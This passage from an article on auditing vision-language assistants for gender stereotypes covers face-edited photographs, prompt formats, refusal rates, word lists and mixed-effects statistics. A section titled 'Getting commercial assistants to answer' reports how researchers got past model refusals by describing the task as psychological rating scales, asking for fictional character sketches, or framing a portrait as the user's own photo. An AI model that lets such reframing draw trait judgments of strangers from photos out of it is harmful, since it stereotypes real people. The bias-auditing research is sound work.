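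A better argument for the claim is that a business suit might raise a competence score by suggesting status, since people in the 2002 surveys rated high-status groups as competent. In the stereotype content model, however, status is a cause of perceived competence, not a part of it. Testing the idea would require separate shifts for "competent" and "intelligent" to compare with those for "friendly" and "honest".

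The claim about warmth has a different weakness. Results for words such as "honest", "loyal" and "trustworthy" barely changed, but that may be only because every face in the benchmark has a neutral expression. Kolli and colleagues never varied the smile, the cue that people tie most closely to warmth.

### Changing the face and keeping the photograph

Results from synthetic people may not hold for real pictures. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from 48 photographs of people in six occupations in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*. An image editor changed each face to show a woman and a man from each of five racial groups, giving 480 pictures, and left the clothes, pose and background alone.

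In one task, the assistants chose between two versions of the same photograph, one showing a man and the other a woman. They tended to pick the man as the higher earner and the woman as the person they would feel more comfortable asking for directions. The question about directions is the closest the study comes to measuring warmth. Clothes and background can't explain these choices, because they were the same in both pictures.

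The prompt for this task had the assistants estimate how people in society might judge others, even if the judgment was a stereotype. As in the 2002 surveys, the answers may therefore reflect what the assistants have learned about other people's opinions. The results are also limited by missing data. About 35 per cent of the comparisons on the directions question dropped out, mostly because an assistant refused or gave inconsistent answers when the pictures were swapped.

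When the assistants saw one picture at a time and estimated a salary, they chose higher salary bands for men. But the evidence for an average gender gap was weaker in this format. Of the eight combinations of assistant and question (salary or education), only one had a confidence interval that excluded zero.

Chen and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro the same questions about VisBias, an earlier set of ordinary photographs with no such control. They measured how far the answers about each gender departed from the answers about everyone:

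| Question and gender | Uncontrolled photographs | Face-only edits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, women | 7.47 | 4.17 | 44% |
| Salary, men | 11.69 | 4.74 | 59% |
| Education, women | 4.02 | 0.82 | 79% |
| Education, men | 7.05 | 0.83 | 88% |

This suggests that much of the difference in ordinary photographs comes from the surroundings, but that some of it remains when the surroundings are the same. The percentages are only a rough guide to how much the surroundings contribute, because the two sets also show different people and this measure tends to be larger in small samples.

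### How feminine or masculine a face looks

Faces vary in how feminine or masculine they look, but every picture so far has been counted as either a woman or a man. *Counterfactually Measuring and Eliminating Social Bias in Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2022) pointed out that gender in an image is a matter of degree.

For *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025) chose 40 photographs of real people, all with neutral expressions and closed mouths. They had 415 participants rate how female the women looked and how male the men looked. Four assistants, including GPT-4 Turbo, then wrote 50 short stories about each person's typical day.

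The researchers measured how similar the stories were by comparing their embeddings. All four assistants wrote more uniform stories about women than about men, and about people who looked more typical of their gender. *More Distinctively Black and Feminine Faces Lead to Increased Stereotyping*, an earlier study of GPT-4V, also found that more feminine faces drew more stereotyping. It is less clear whether typical looks matter more for women. The link was stronger for women in GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2 and stronger for men in Ovis1.6, with no reliable difference in BLIP-3.

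An assistant can stereotype one gender without producing a gap between the average scores for men and women. Suppose it gives every woman a warmth score of 0.60, while its scores for men range from 0.30 to 0.90 and also average 0.60. The gap is zero, but the assistant treats the women as interchangeable. An auditor can catch this by reporting the spread of scores for each gender alongside the averages.

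The same stories showed no consistent difference in what the assistants associated with women and men. GPT-4 Turbo's stories about women involved basketball slightly more often, BLIP-3's involved healthcare more often, and two assistants showed opposite gender differences on appearance. More typical faces did not strengthen these associations. However, none of the four topics that Lee and colleagues could interpret (basketball, art, healthcare and appearance) is a trait. A story can describe a nurse's day without showing whether she is kind or capable, so the study provides little evidence about warmth and competence.

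Repeated names may also explain the result on uniformity more simply. The researchers removed the characters' names before analysing the topics, but they don't mention doing so for the similarity scores. If an assistant gave many of its women the same name, that alone would make their stories look more alike.

### Should an audit remove gendered cues at all?

Some researchers doubt that controlling for these cues is right. People recognise gender partly by hair, clothes, make-up and perhaps the way someone smiles. An auditor who makes all of these equal may find no gap because the two faces are now nearly identical, with most of what made them look like a woman and a man removed. Hirota and colleagues call this danger "overadjustment". StylisticBias is an example, since its small gender effect comes from faces without make-up or jewellery.

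The objection to controlling for visual cues is sound for some cues but not others. Lipstick and long hair are part of how many women present themselves, so an assistant that rates people differently because of them will treat women and men differently in practice. A kitchen in the background or a warm tint has more to do with the photographer, or with how somebody collected the pictures, than with the person shown, so controlling for such cues loses little.

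For cues such as smiles and make-up, the controlled and uncontrolled gaps answer different questions. The uncontrolled gap estimates what will happen to women and men who upload pictures like those in the set. The controlled gap shows whether the assistant would still treat them differently if they looked alike in other ways. Neither can replace the other, and they can even point in opposite directions. Take the assistant from the opening example, but suppose that it gives women who don't smile a score of 0.40 instead of 0.50:

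| Photographs | Women | Men | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Not smiling | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| All (70% of women and 40% of men smile) | 0.68 | 0.62 | +0.06 |

The assistant seems to favour women on average, yet it penalises every woman who doesn't smile. The gender gap here depends on whether people smile, so there is no single gap "with smiling held constant". CLIP's scores for smiling women and men show that this can happen in a real model. An auditor should report the gap separately for smiling and unsmiling faces, as well as overall.

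### What the editing adds

Controlled pictures also introduce their own errors, because the programs that make them have learned gender stereotypes too. Kolli and colleagues had to drop braids and buns for men because their generator rarely produced them and drew them badly. An assistant might have rated those men lower because they looked odd. Hirota and colleagues used blurs and black patches instead of generated edits, which they feared would add new biases.

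In one of several checks on their edits, Chen and colleagues found that the expression in 12.1 per cent of the pictures did not match the usual one for that photograph. Leaving those pictures out hardly changed the results of the directions question (a correlation of .94 with the full results). But the check sorted faces only into smiling, neutral and serious, so it would not detect whether the editor gave women slightly softer smiles.

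A woman's face on a man's body might also confuse an assistant. The salary gap in men's favour was 0.112 when the edited face matched the gender of the original person, compared with 0.129 for all pictures. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that mismatched bodies don't cause the gap. But the matched pictures compare women in women's clothes with men in men's clothes, which are the differences the editing was meant to remove. The mismatched pictures are more informative, because if clothes and posture caused the gap, it should shrink or reverse when a man's face appears on a woman's body. It was slightly larger in those pictures, at 0.148. If the published gaps all point the same way, the face seems to matter more than the clothes.

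Chen and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they remade 12 of the photographs with a second image editor and compared the gender gaps for each occupation. In three of the six combinations of assistant and question, the gap had the same direction with both editors for only half the occupations, as expected by chance. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since each occupation had only two photographs. Even so, an auditor who relies on edited pictures should use at least two editors and distrust any gap that appears with only one.

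None of these studies measures how much of an assistant's warmth gap comes from smiles. Hausladen and colleagues varied the smile but tested CLIP rather than an assistant. Among the studies of assistants, Kolli and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used only neutral faces, Chen and colleagues tried to hold expressions fixed, and Hirota and colleagues used ordinary photographs but did not alter the smiles. A fairly simple experiment could fill this gap by showing an assistant the same women and men with and without a smile, and asking whether each is friendly, honest, capable and assertive. The questions could also cover VL-Gender's emotion words, such as "moody" and "passionate".

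## How much does the result depend on how the assistant is asked?

InstructBLIP gave contradictory results on warmth, perhaps partly because it was asked for a rating in one case and a description in the other. Auditors mostly use four request formats, and each one limits what the answers can show.

| Format | What it can reveal | What it forces | Use on closed commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
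| Yes, no or unsure | How strongly a model links one trait to a picture | A verdict on a trait the auditor chose | Written answers only, and many refusals |
| Choice between opposites ("friendly" or "unfriendly") | A leaning too weak to change a rating | A side, even if the model has no basis for one | Possible, but the kinder word may always win |
| Rating scale | Differences of degree | A number | Possible, but needs repeated runs |
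| Open description | Which traits come up unprompted | Very little, so the auditor must score the text | Possible, with few refusals |

Companies that sell closed models generally don't give outsiders the probability of each answer, so an auditor has to work with the text.

Letting the assistant answer "neither" changes the result. *SPAGBias* (2026) asked seven language models which gender they associate with various spaces, with and without that option. The option sharply raised the number of non-answers and hid leanings that the two-way choice had shown. It also made the remaining answers look extreme. For example, if a model answers "neither" 98 times and "women" twice, all of its gendered answers favour women, even though it gave only two.

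Open descriptions avoid most refusals because they don't require the model to make a judgment. *VisBias* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) used them alongside direct questions, and had models fill in a form with 20 personal details. The drawback of open descriptions is that they cover the whole picture, so the kitchen behind a woman can affect her score.

### Changing the words of the question

Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) tested how much the wording of a yes-or-no question matters in *Ask Me Again Differently*. They took 100 trait words from a list with human ratings of valence, half from the most favourable and half from the most unfavourable. They put each word into five questions, such as "Is the person in the image honest?" and "Does the person look honest?" Five small open models answered every question about each of 5,010 photographs, which came to about 2.5 million questions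 per model. The score was the probability of "yes".

The wording significantly changed the average probability of "yes", but that doesn't establish that it changed the measured bias. If a new wording raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.60 for women and from 0.30 to 0.50 for men, the gender gap is still 0.10. The wordings also differ slightly in meaning, since someone can look honest without being honest.

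The gender results are the share of words for which a group scored above the overall average:

| Model | Favourable words: women | Favourable words: men | Unfavourable words: women | Unfavourable words: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2, 3B | 68% | 16% | 0% | 86% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54% | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54% | 26% | 6% | 62% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 44% | 34% | 0% | 98% |
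| BLIP-2, 2.7B | 4% | 30% | 0% | 72% |

All five models assigned the unfavourable words to men, as VL-Gender's models tended to do. LLaVA assigned all 50 to men, including "stupid" and "idiotic". This strengthens the case for a general valence effect, although Malik and colleagues note that they did not control for facial expressions.

The table also allows an indirect estimate of how often the wording mattered. Under the published rule, a word counts for a group that is above average in at least one of the five wordings. With equal numbers of women and men, one gender or the other must be above average for each wording, so the women's and men's shares of words should add up to at least 100 per cent. For LLaVA's favourable words they add up to 76. The figures make more sense if a word counted only when the group was above average in all five wordings. In that case, the direction of LLaVA's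 gender gap depended on the wording for the missing 24 per cent of favourable words. Across the five models, the missing share runs from 16 to 66 per cent for favourable words and from 0 to 32 per cent for unfavourable ones. This inference from the totals fails if the overall average came from a different set of pictures.

The study's summary score has a related weakness. It counts a trait as biased if any of the five wordings gives a difference at the 0.05 level. An unbiased model would therefore score up to

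1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

or 23 traits out of 100, and with 20 wordings up to 64. The actual scores, from 98 to 100, are far too high for chance to explain, but they barely distinguish the models. An auditor would learn more from the gap for each wording, reported separately.

### Written answers and the probabilities behind them

A model that writes "yes" or "no" discards information. Suppose it gives the same probability of "yes" to every woman and another to every man, and writes whichever answer is likelier:

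| Probability of "yes", women | Probability of "yes", men | Gap in probabilities | Gap in written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | −0.02 | −1.00 |

Written answers hide the larger difference and turn the smaller one into a complete split.

Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, measured how much this matters for emotions in faces. They used 2,500 generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated on 40 emotions from 0 to 7. Eleven open models rated the same portraits, and the researchers compared the models' ratings with the experts' on the five emotions the experts agreed on most. Their measure of agreement is 1 when two raters match perfectly and about 0 when they match only by chance.

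When the models wrote one list of ratings per face, they averaged 0.425, which is lower than the agreement between two experts (0.468). When the researchers asked about one emotion at a time and read the probability of "yes", the same models averaged 0.553. A test on 500 of the portraits separated the two changes:

| Question and reading | Agreement with an expert |
|---|---|
| One written list of emotions | 0.41 |
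| One emotion at a time, written digit from 0 to 7 | 0.47 |
| Same question, digits averaged by their probabilities | 0.52 |
| One emotion at a time, probability of "yes" | 0.53 |

About half of the improvement came from asking one question at a time, which also works on a closed model. The other half requires access to the model's probabilities. Averaging 16 lists written by the models did not help. A bare written "yes" or "no" scored 0.36, worse than the list, because it can't express degrees.

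Asking for a fixed number of answers can distort the results even more. When a prompt required exactly 25 emotions per face, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts no better than chance (−0.001). Its agreement was 0.432 under another prompt, which included worked examples and set no quota. An auditor who asks for five keywords about a stranger may likewise get words that the model added only to reach five.

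The lesson about accuracy doesn't apply to traits, though the lesson about method should. An expression is visible, so closer agreement with experts means that a model reads faces better than its written answers suggest. Honesty isn't visible in a portrait, so a finer reading of the model's answer only gives a more precise measure of how strongly it associates the portrait with honesty. Even for emotions, accuracy on real photographs of posed expressions rose by only three percentage points on average, and two of the eleven models got worse.

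Probabilities can mislead too. Three of the models put almost no probability on "yes" or "no" until Hallmen and colleagues started the reply for them with "Answer:". Without that opening, a score would have compared two answers the model was very unlikely to give. An auditor should check how much probability falls on the permitted answers.

### Refusals and "unsure" answers

In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, the share of "unsure" answers ranged from 9 per cent in the LLaVA-1.5 family to 31 per cent in Phi-3.5-Vision. Girrbach and colleagues consider such low rates a bias in themselves, because the models usually gave a definite answer that no picture could support.

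Newer models decline to answer far more often. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) sampled 300 of VL-Gender's prompts and had people check every reply. They counted "unsure" as a refusal.

| Model | Refused or unsure |
|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, 38B | 71% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32B | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 97% |
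| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98% |

GPT-5 left about nine usable answers out of 300, far too few to compare women with men.

Refusal rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies define refusal differently. *CSR-Bench* (2026) scores any reply as a refusal if it says that a picture is an unreliable basis for judging personality, so "I can't be certain, but she seems kind" could count as a refusal even though it assigns a trait. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) counts empty replies as refusals, and these made up about 8 per cent of all replies from the two models that refused most.

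Selective refusals can create a gender gap or hide one. Suppose an auditor asks whether each of 100 women and 100 men is competent. The assistant answers for every man, but it declines for some women whom it would otherwise have called incompetent:

| | Women: yes / no / refused | Men: yes / no / refused | Gap without refusals | Gap among the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals create a gap | 60 / 20 / 20 | 60 / 40 / 0 | 0 | 0.75 − 0.60 = +0.15 |
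| Refusals hide a gap | 50 / 20 / 30 | 70 / 30 / 0 | −0.20 | 0.71 − 0.70 = +0.01 |

Dividing by all 100 pictures would give the correct gap here, but only because every refusal replaced a "no", which the auditor can't know. It is safer to calculate the gap twice, once counting every refusal as a "no" and once counting every refusal as a "yes". In the second row, the share of women called competent then lies between 0.50 and 0.80, and the gap between −0.20 and +0.10. The auditor should also report the difference in refusal rates, which is 30 percentage points.

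The evidence for such selective refusal is better for ethnicity than for gender. In the study by Liao and colleagues, Qwen2-VL refused 51 per cent of questions about pictures of Asian people and 35 per cent about pictures of Black people, while four of the six models, including GPT-4o-mini, refused almost nothing. For text requests, *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models complied most often with requests about men or women and, except for GPT-4o, least often with requests about transgender people. Comparing only women and men would have missed most of that difference. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) treats refusals as a gap in bias tests that score only content, and cites work by Luo and colleagues on gendered disparities in vision-language models' responses.

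Prompts that urge caution can make the problem worse. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling a text model to be careful raised its refusal rate.

### Getting commercial assistants to answer

An assistant that refuses most questions in one set may still judge strangers in another. GPT-5 declined nearly all of the VL-Gender prompts, but it consistently picked the more competent-looking face when Lehr and colleagues made it choose between two computer-generated ones.

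The stated purpose of the task can matter as much as the question. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (September 2026) asked GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 to rate the attractiveness of 102 faces. Some of the models refused in pilot tests. The researchers then described the task as giving numerical ratings on standard psychological scales, and only 10 of 6,324 requests were refused, all by Claude.

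The same study shows how many runs a rating scale can need. On a measure where 1 means that two runs rank and score the faces identically, a single run reached .79 for GPT and Claude, .70 for Gemini and .32 for Grok. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of *k* runs is

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the reliability of one run. The researchers used 6 runs for GPT and Claude, 9 for Gemini and 41 for Grok, and in each case that is the smallest number that brings the average to .95. An auditor who asked each model once would have much noisier data from Grok, and could mistake the noise for a difference between assistants.

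Asking for fiction is another way around a refusal. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, October 2026) reports that a Gemini and a GPT model consistently declined to say whether a person in a picture was gay. When asked to sketch the person as a character in a novel, the models supplied a personality. One sketch gave a man a warm smile and an "easygoing demeanor and determination", which covers both warmth and competence. The GPT model also sometimes refused and sometimes accepted the same request to alter a picture, so an auditor can't infer a fixed policy from one refusal.

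Hirota and colleagues attached a portrait as the user's own photo and asked for a story about an imaginary person, including that character's job and personality, rather than asking about the person in the portrait. No model refused. Each detail's score is the difference between the share of its uses that occur in stories for women and the share that occur in stories for men. If the job "nurse" appears in 30 stories for women and 10 for men, its score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. GPT-5 averaged 0.15 over all details, and the open models ranged from 0.21 to 0.48.

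These scores would be above zero even for an unbiased model, because a job that appears in only one story counts as completely one-sided. They also measure something different from a trait audit, since a model may give the character the user's gender and then choose a job to suit that character, without attributing anything to the person in the photo.

Indirect methods can also measure trait associations. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) estimated which facial features Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash associate with a trustworthy face. The estimates for how feminine such a face looks were 0.43, 0.37 and 0.60. Their uncertainty ranges overlap too widely to establish a gender association in any of the three models.

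### Choosing between two compliments

An assistant that does answer may rate everyone favorably. If it gives every sitter 9 out of 10 for both warmth and competence, the measured gender gaps are zero, and ratings this close to the top of the scale leave little room for differences. A choice between "friendly" and "unfriendly" has the same problem, since the assistant can always pick "friendly".

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested a remedy from personality testing, where job applicants have a similar reason to choose flattering answers. Nine commercial models answered a personality questionnaire as 50 invented people with known traits, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression.

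With ordinary rating scales, the second instruction significantly shifted scores in the flattering direction in all 45 combinations of five traits and nine models. The researchers then asked the models to choose the more accurate of two statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable. The statements in each pair differed by at most 0.18 on a nine-point desirability scale, as rated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant.

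The method suits an audit of warmth and competence because the favourable words on both dimensions are compliments. On the list that Malik and colleagues used, "friendly" has a valence of 2.32 and "intelligent" 2.34, so a tendency to give compliments doesn't favour either word when an assistant has to choose between them.

The choice shows only the contrast gap (warmth minus competence), however:

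| Hypothetical assistant | Warmth gap | Competence gap | Result of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats women and men alike | 0 | 0 | No gender difference |
| Kinder to women on everything | +1 | +1 | No gender difference |
| Traditional stereotype | +1 | −1 | "Friendly" more often for women |

The general kindness in the second row cancels out, so an auditor needs ratings as well.

Counting the choices can also mislead. If an assistant picks "friendly" for 70 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the warmth gap is +0.20 and the competence gap is automatically −0.20, regardless of what the model associates with competence. Okada and colleagues avoid this by fitting a statistical model to comparisons among five traits. This approach is harder with only two traits, because an equal rise in both may leave every choice unchanged.

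The pairs also recovered the invented people's traits somewhat less well than the ratings did. Part of the difference may come from having half as many answers, since 60 statements make 30 pairs. The experiment used text and told the models to present themselves favorably, so its results don't show how well the method would work when an assistant describes a stranger in a photograph.

### Stated impressions and internal ones

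With an open model, a researcher can look for an impression that the model doesn't state. In *Artificial Impressions*, a study of text, Deas and McKeown had three language models write messages as users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". They then showed each model its own messages and asked for its impression of the writer. In one version the question seemed to come from the writer ("What is your impression of me?"), and in the other it came from a third party. The table shows how often the answer matched the original trait. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

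| Model | Warmth: "me" | Warmth: an author | Competence: "me" | Competence: an author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 48% | 62% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 52% | 81% | 52% | 65% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 48% | 74% | 57% | 61% |

The models did so badly on "me" because they nearly always called the user warm and competent. Versions without chatbot training did not necessarily show this preference, which fits Nicolas and Caliskan's suggestion that such training makes answers more favourable.

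Deas and McKeown also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the trait from the numbers inside a model while it processes the message. The probes were right about 80 to 90 per cent of the time for warmth and 75 to 85 per cent for competence. The comparison favours the probes because they learned from many thousands of labelled messages, while the models had to answer without examples. A probe also shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. But when they ran the probes on real users' messages, lower competence scores went with more hedging in the replies of all three models. An impression the model would not state may therefore still affect how it replies to a user.

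If the same holds for pictures, an assistant could call every woman and every man competent and still give women and men different advice. The difference between "me" and "an author" also suggests a test that works on closed models. An auditor could show the same portraits twice, once as the user's own photo and once as a photo of a stranger, and compare the gender gaps.

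## Which set of test items should an auditor use?

An auditor can find a gap only on traits that the questions cover, regardless of phrasing. The three main options are an ad hoc list like VL-Gender's, a questionnaire on warmth and competence, and a questionnaire on the four facets plus a few other dimensions.

The best comparison would use all three sets of items to question the same assistants about the same pictures, but nobody appears to have published such a study. Choi and colleagues compared BASIC's warmth and competence scores with a sentiment score, not with a trait list. For now, the reasons to prefer one set over another come from arithmetic, human data and studies of how language models answer questionnaires.

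### One assistant, three results

Suppose an assistant has these gender gaps (the numbers are invented):

| Facet | Gender gap |
|---|---|
| Sociability | +0.08 |
| Morality | +0.04 |
| Ability | +0.03 |
| Assertiveness | −0.06 |

One overall score averages all four:

(0.08 + 0.04 + 0.03 − 0.06) ÷ 4 ≈ +0.02

Two dimensions give

warmth gap = (0.08 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = +0.06

competence gap = (0.03 − 0.06) ÷ 2 = −0.015

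An auditor who used only the overall score would report that the assistant slightly favours women. Separate scores for warmth and competence would show that the difference is in warmth and that competence is nearly equal. Only the facet scores show that the assistant attributes less assertiveness to women.

An ad hoc list can give a result anywhere in this range. A recruiter's list with two ability words and eight assertiveness words would average −0.04 for the same assistant. Reporting every word separately, as VL-Gender does, avoids this averaging, but it still can't reveal a gap on "decisive" if the list omits that word. The two-dimensional questionnaire is based on a theory but still misses the assertiveness gap.

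People's answers show the same problem. Hentschel, Heilman and Peus (2019), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes*, had 628 Americans rate men in general, women in general or themselves on seven-point scales. The table gives the average rating of women minus the average rating of men.

| Scale | Female raters | Male raters |
|---|---|---|
| Agency, all items | −0.10 | −0.43 |
| Competence at tasks | +0.19 | +0.05 |
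| Leadership competence | −0.08 | −0.44 |
| Independence | −0.04 | −0.58 |
| Assertiveness | −0.44 | −0.74 |
| Communion, all items | +1.13 | +0.85 |
| Concern for others | +0.97 | +0.86 |
| Sociability | +0.93 | +0.76 |
| Emotional sensitivity | +1.63 | +0.96 |

Female raters saw a reliable difference between women and men in assertiveness, but not in the overall agency score. The usual reliability check would not have revealed that the overall score missed this difference, because the 15 agency items had a reliability of .93.

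The three narrower communion scales all gave results in the same direction, so a single warmth score would have lost little information. Splitting competence into narrower scales therefore matters more than splitting warmth, at least for gender.

### What each set does well

| | Ad hoc list | Warmth and competence | Facets with added dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known gender stereotypes | Depends on which words are on it | Finds the warmth gap, can hide the assertiveness gap | Finds both |
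| Trait or valence? | Usually mixed | Mixed if every high word is a compliment | Separable for some facets |
| Reliability | One word per trait, so noisy | Best, with many words per score | Fewer words per score for the same effort |
| Comparison with people | Few matching data | Most data, much of it from weak scales | Good data on women and men as groups, less on faces |
| Power to surprise | Some | Very little | Some, from the added dimensions |
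| Meaning for harm | Clear for single words such as "lead" | Vague | Fairly clear, since a leadership post calls for assertiveness |

The facets are the best choice for a gender audit, but they need more questions. With only 16 words, an auditor has eight for each of the two dimensions or four for each facet, so the facet scores will be noisier. If the facets of warmth show similar gender gaps, the auditor can combine them afterwards, but can't split a combined score into facets if the questionnaire didn't include words for each one.

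Ad hoc lists have one advantage in that they can contain words no theory would suggest. An auditor could get this benefit more systematically by comparing a facet questionnaire with words people use unprompted, then adding words where it has gaps. Lin and colleagues made this kind of comparison after choosing 100 words for describing faces, a list that left out words that were rare, unclear or close in meaning to others. They compared the list with 973 words that people had written about the faces unprompted, and all but two ("moving" and "round") were reasonably close to something on it.

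### Choosing the words

Each facet needs words for both its high and its low end. Studies of language models' own "personalities" show what happens otherwise. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models questionnaires and tasks designed for people. They treated each answer as

answer = midpoint ± trait + response bias + noise

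A trait pushes answers to "I worry about things" and its reverse, "I keep my cool", in opposite directions, while response bias, a habit of choosing one end of the scale whatever the question, pushes both the same way. On the personality questionnaire, this bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models and 9 to 16 per cent of those between people. Questionnaires with few or no reversed items looked very reliable (.85 to .96), but when about half the items were reversed, the models' consistency fell to around zero.

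A gender audit is partly protected, because a bias that is equal for women and men cancels out of the gap. It doesn't cancel if the assistant agrees more readily when the picture shows a woman. Suppose it says "yes" to both "friendly" and "unfriendly" 10 percentage points more often for women:

trait gap = (gap on high words − gap on low words) ÷ 2 = (0.10 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0

agreement gap = (gap on high words + gap on low words) ÷ 2 = (0.10 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = +0.10

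With "friendly" alone, the auditor would have reported a warmth stereotype.

Using both ends doesn't remove flattery, though. An assistant that prefers to compliment women will say "yes" to "friendly" and "no" to "unfriendly", exactly as if it saw women as warmer. To separate the two, the auditor needs some high words that are insults and some low words that are compliments. Here is an invented example for assertiveness:

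| | Favourable word | Unfavourable word |
|---|---|---|
| High assertiveness | confident: −0.02 | domineering: −0.10 |
| Low assertiveness | easygoing: +0.10 | timid: +0.02 |

The high words average −0.06 and the low words +0.06, so the assertiveness gap is (−0.06 − 0.06) ÷ 2 = −0.06. The favourable words average +0.04 and the unfavourable ones −0.04, so the valence gap is +0.04 in women's favour. An auditor who used only "confident" and "timid", the obvious pair of opposites, would get an assertiveness gap of −0.02, because the valence gap would offset most of the stereotype.

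Pairing opposite traits that are equally flattering works well for assertiveness and emotionality. It is harder for sociability, where "reserved" is a mild compliment at best, and nearly impossible for morality, where "dishonest" is almost always an insult. For those two, the auditor can only match words across facets, so that compliments about honesty are about as strong as compliments about intelligence. A general preference for complimenting women should then raise attributions of both traits to women by a similar amount.

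The words should also be about equally common. The stereotype dictionaries include rare words such as "undedicated" and "unperceptive", both listed in *Artificial Impressions*. If an assistant almost never says "yes" to such words, any measured gender gap will be small.

A possible starting set looks like this:

| Dimension | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Sociability | friendly, sociable | unfriendly, reserved |
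| Morality | honest, trustworthy | dishonest, untrustworthy |
| Ability | competent, intelligent | incompetent, unintelligent |
| Assertiveness | confident, domineering | timid, easygoing |
| Status | wealthy, educated | poor, uneducated |
| Appearance | attractive, stylish | unattractive, unstylish |
| Emotionality | passionate, moody | calm, unfeeling |

Many of these words come from Kolli and colleagues' pairs of opposites.

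Human raters should check which category each word belongs to, because researchers classify some words differently. *The many faces of compensation*, a study that used face images, counted "hardworking" as ability, though others might call it assertiveness. The dictionaries list "competitive" under ability, but Hentschel and colleagues put it under assertiveness.

An auditor should give each of the last three dimensions its own score. Without status and appearance words, an auditor can't tell whether a suit made someone look competent or just rich. Emotionality belongs on the list because the largest gap in the human ratings above was in emotional sensitivity. Kolli and colleagues made assistants choose between "rational" and "emotional", but a person can be both, so asking about each separately is better.

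### Pictures, phrasings and refusals

The main set should consist of matched pairs of pictures with the same scene and expression, one showing a woman and the other a man. The people could smile in half the pairs and look neutral in the other half, so that the auditor can report the gender gap for each expression. A second set of ordinary photographs would show what users are likely to encounter.

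The auditor should ask every question in several phrasings and with the order of the options swapped, starting a new conversation each time. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites research in which models described themselves more flatteringly as the questions accumulated, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. An assistant's descriptions of other people might change in the same way.

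Auditors should record refusals and "unsure" answers in their own column, because declining to judge is the best available answer when the question is whether a stranger in a photograph is honest. *AIPsychoBench* (2025), by contrast, treats very neutral answers as a problem because they can make a questionnaire invalid.

An auditor should also check that a model's answers vary. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number for every item on the personality questionnaire. In an audit, such a model would have a gender gap of exactly zero and look perfectly fair, even though its answers are uninformative.

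### Estimating the gaps

A t-test on thousands of answers treats them as independent, although many concern the same face or the same word. A mixed-effects model takes this into account. For one facet, with the low words reversed, it can be written as

score = average + gap × woman + word + pair + (word's own gap + pair's own gap) × woman + noise

Here "woman" is 1 for a picture of a woman and 0 for a picture of a man. The "word" and "pair" terms are random effects, which treat the words and pairs in the audit as samples from a larger set. They allow for words that get a "yes" more often and for scenes that make everyone look friendlier. The terms in brackets let the gender gap differ from word to word and from pair to pair. Further terms can do the same for phrasings.

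In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) used a model of this kind to test seven text models for gender bias, with random effects for sentence templates and trait words. Their formula lets some words score higher than others but assumes the gender gap is the same for every word. If an auditor wants to draw conclusions about assertiveness in general, and not just about the words tested, this assumption makes the result look more certain than it is.

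The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimated gap, shows how much this matters:

standard error = √(*W* ÷ *J* + *P* ÷ *n* + 2 × *N* ÷ (*J* × *n*))

*J* is the number of words and *n* the number of pairs. *W* and *P* are the variances of the gap between words and between pairs, and *N* is the variance of the noise. Suppose the corresponding standard deviations are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.30:

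| Words | Pairs of pictures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 500 | 0.023 |
| 8 | 5,000 | 0.021 |
| 16 | 500 | 0.017 |
| 32 | 500 | 0.013 |

Doubling the number of words helps more than using ten times as many pictures, which makes little difference. Yet audits have tended to use huge picture sets and short word lists. An analysis that ignored the differences between words would give 0.009 for the first row and make the auditor far too confident.

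If the audit compares several assistants, the statistical model also needs a term for each pairing of question and picture, since all the assistants answer the same ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about groups of related test questions, where a term for the group alone adds little precision to the comparison between language models.

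### When is a gap too small to matter?

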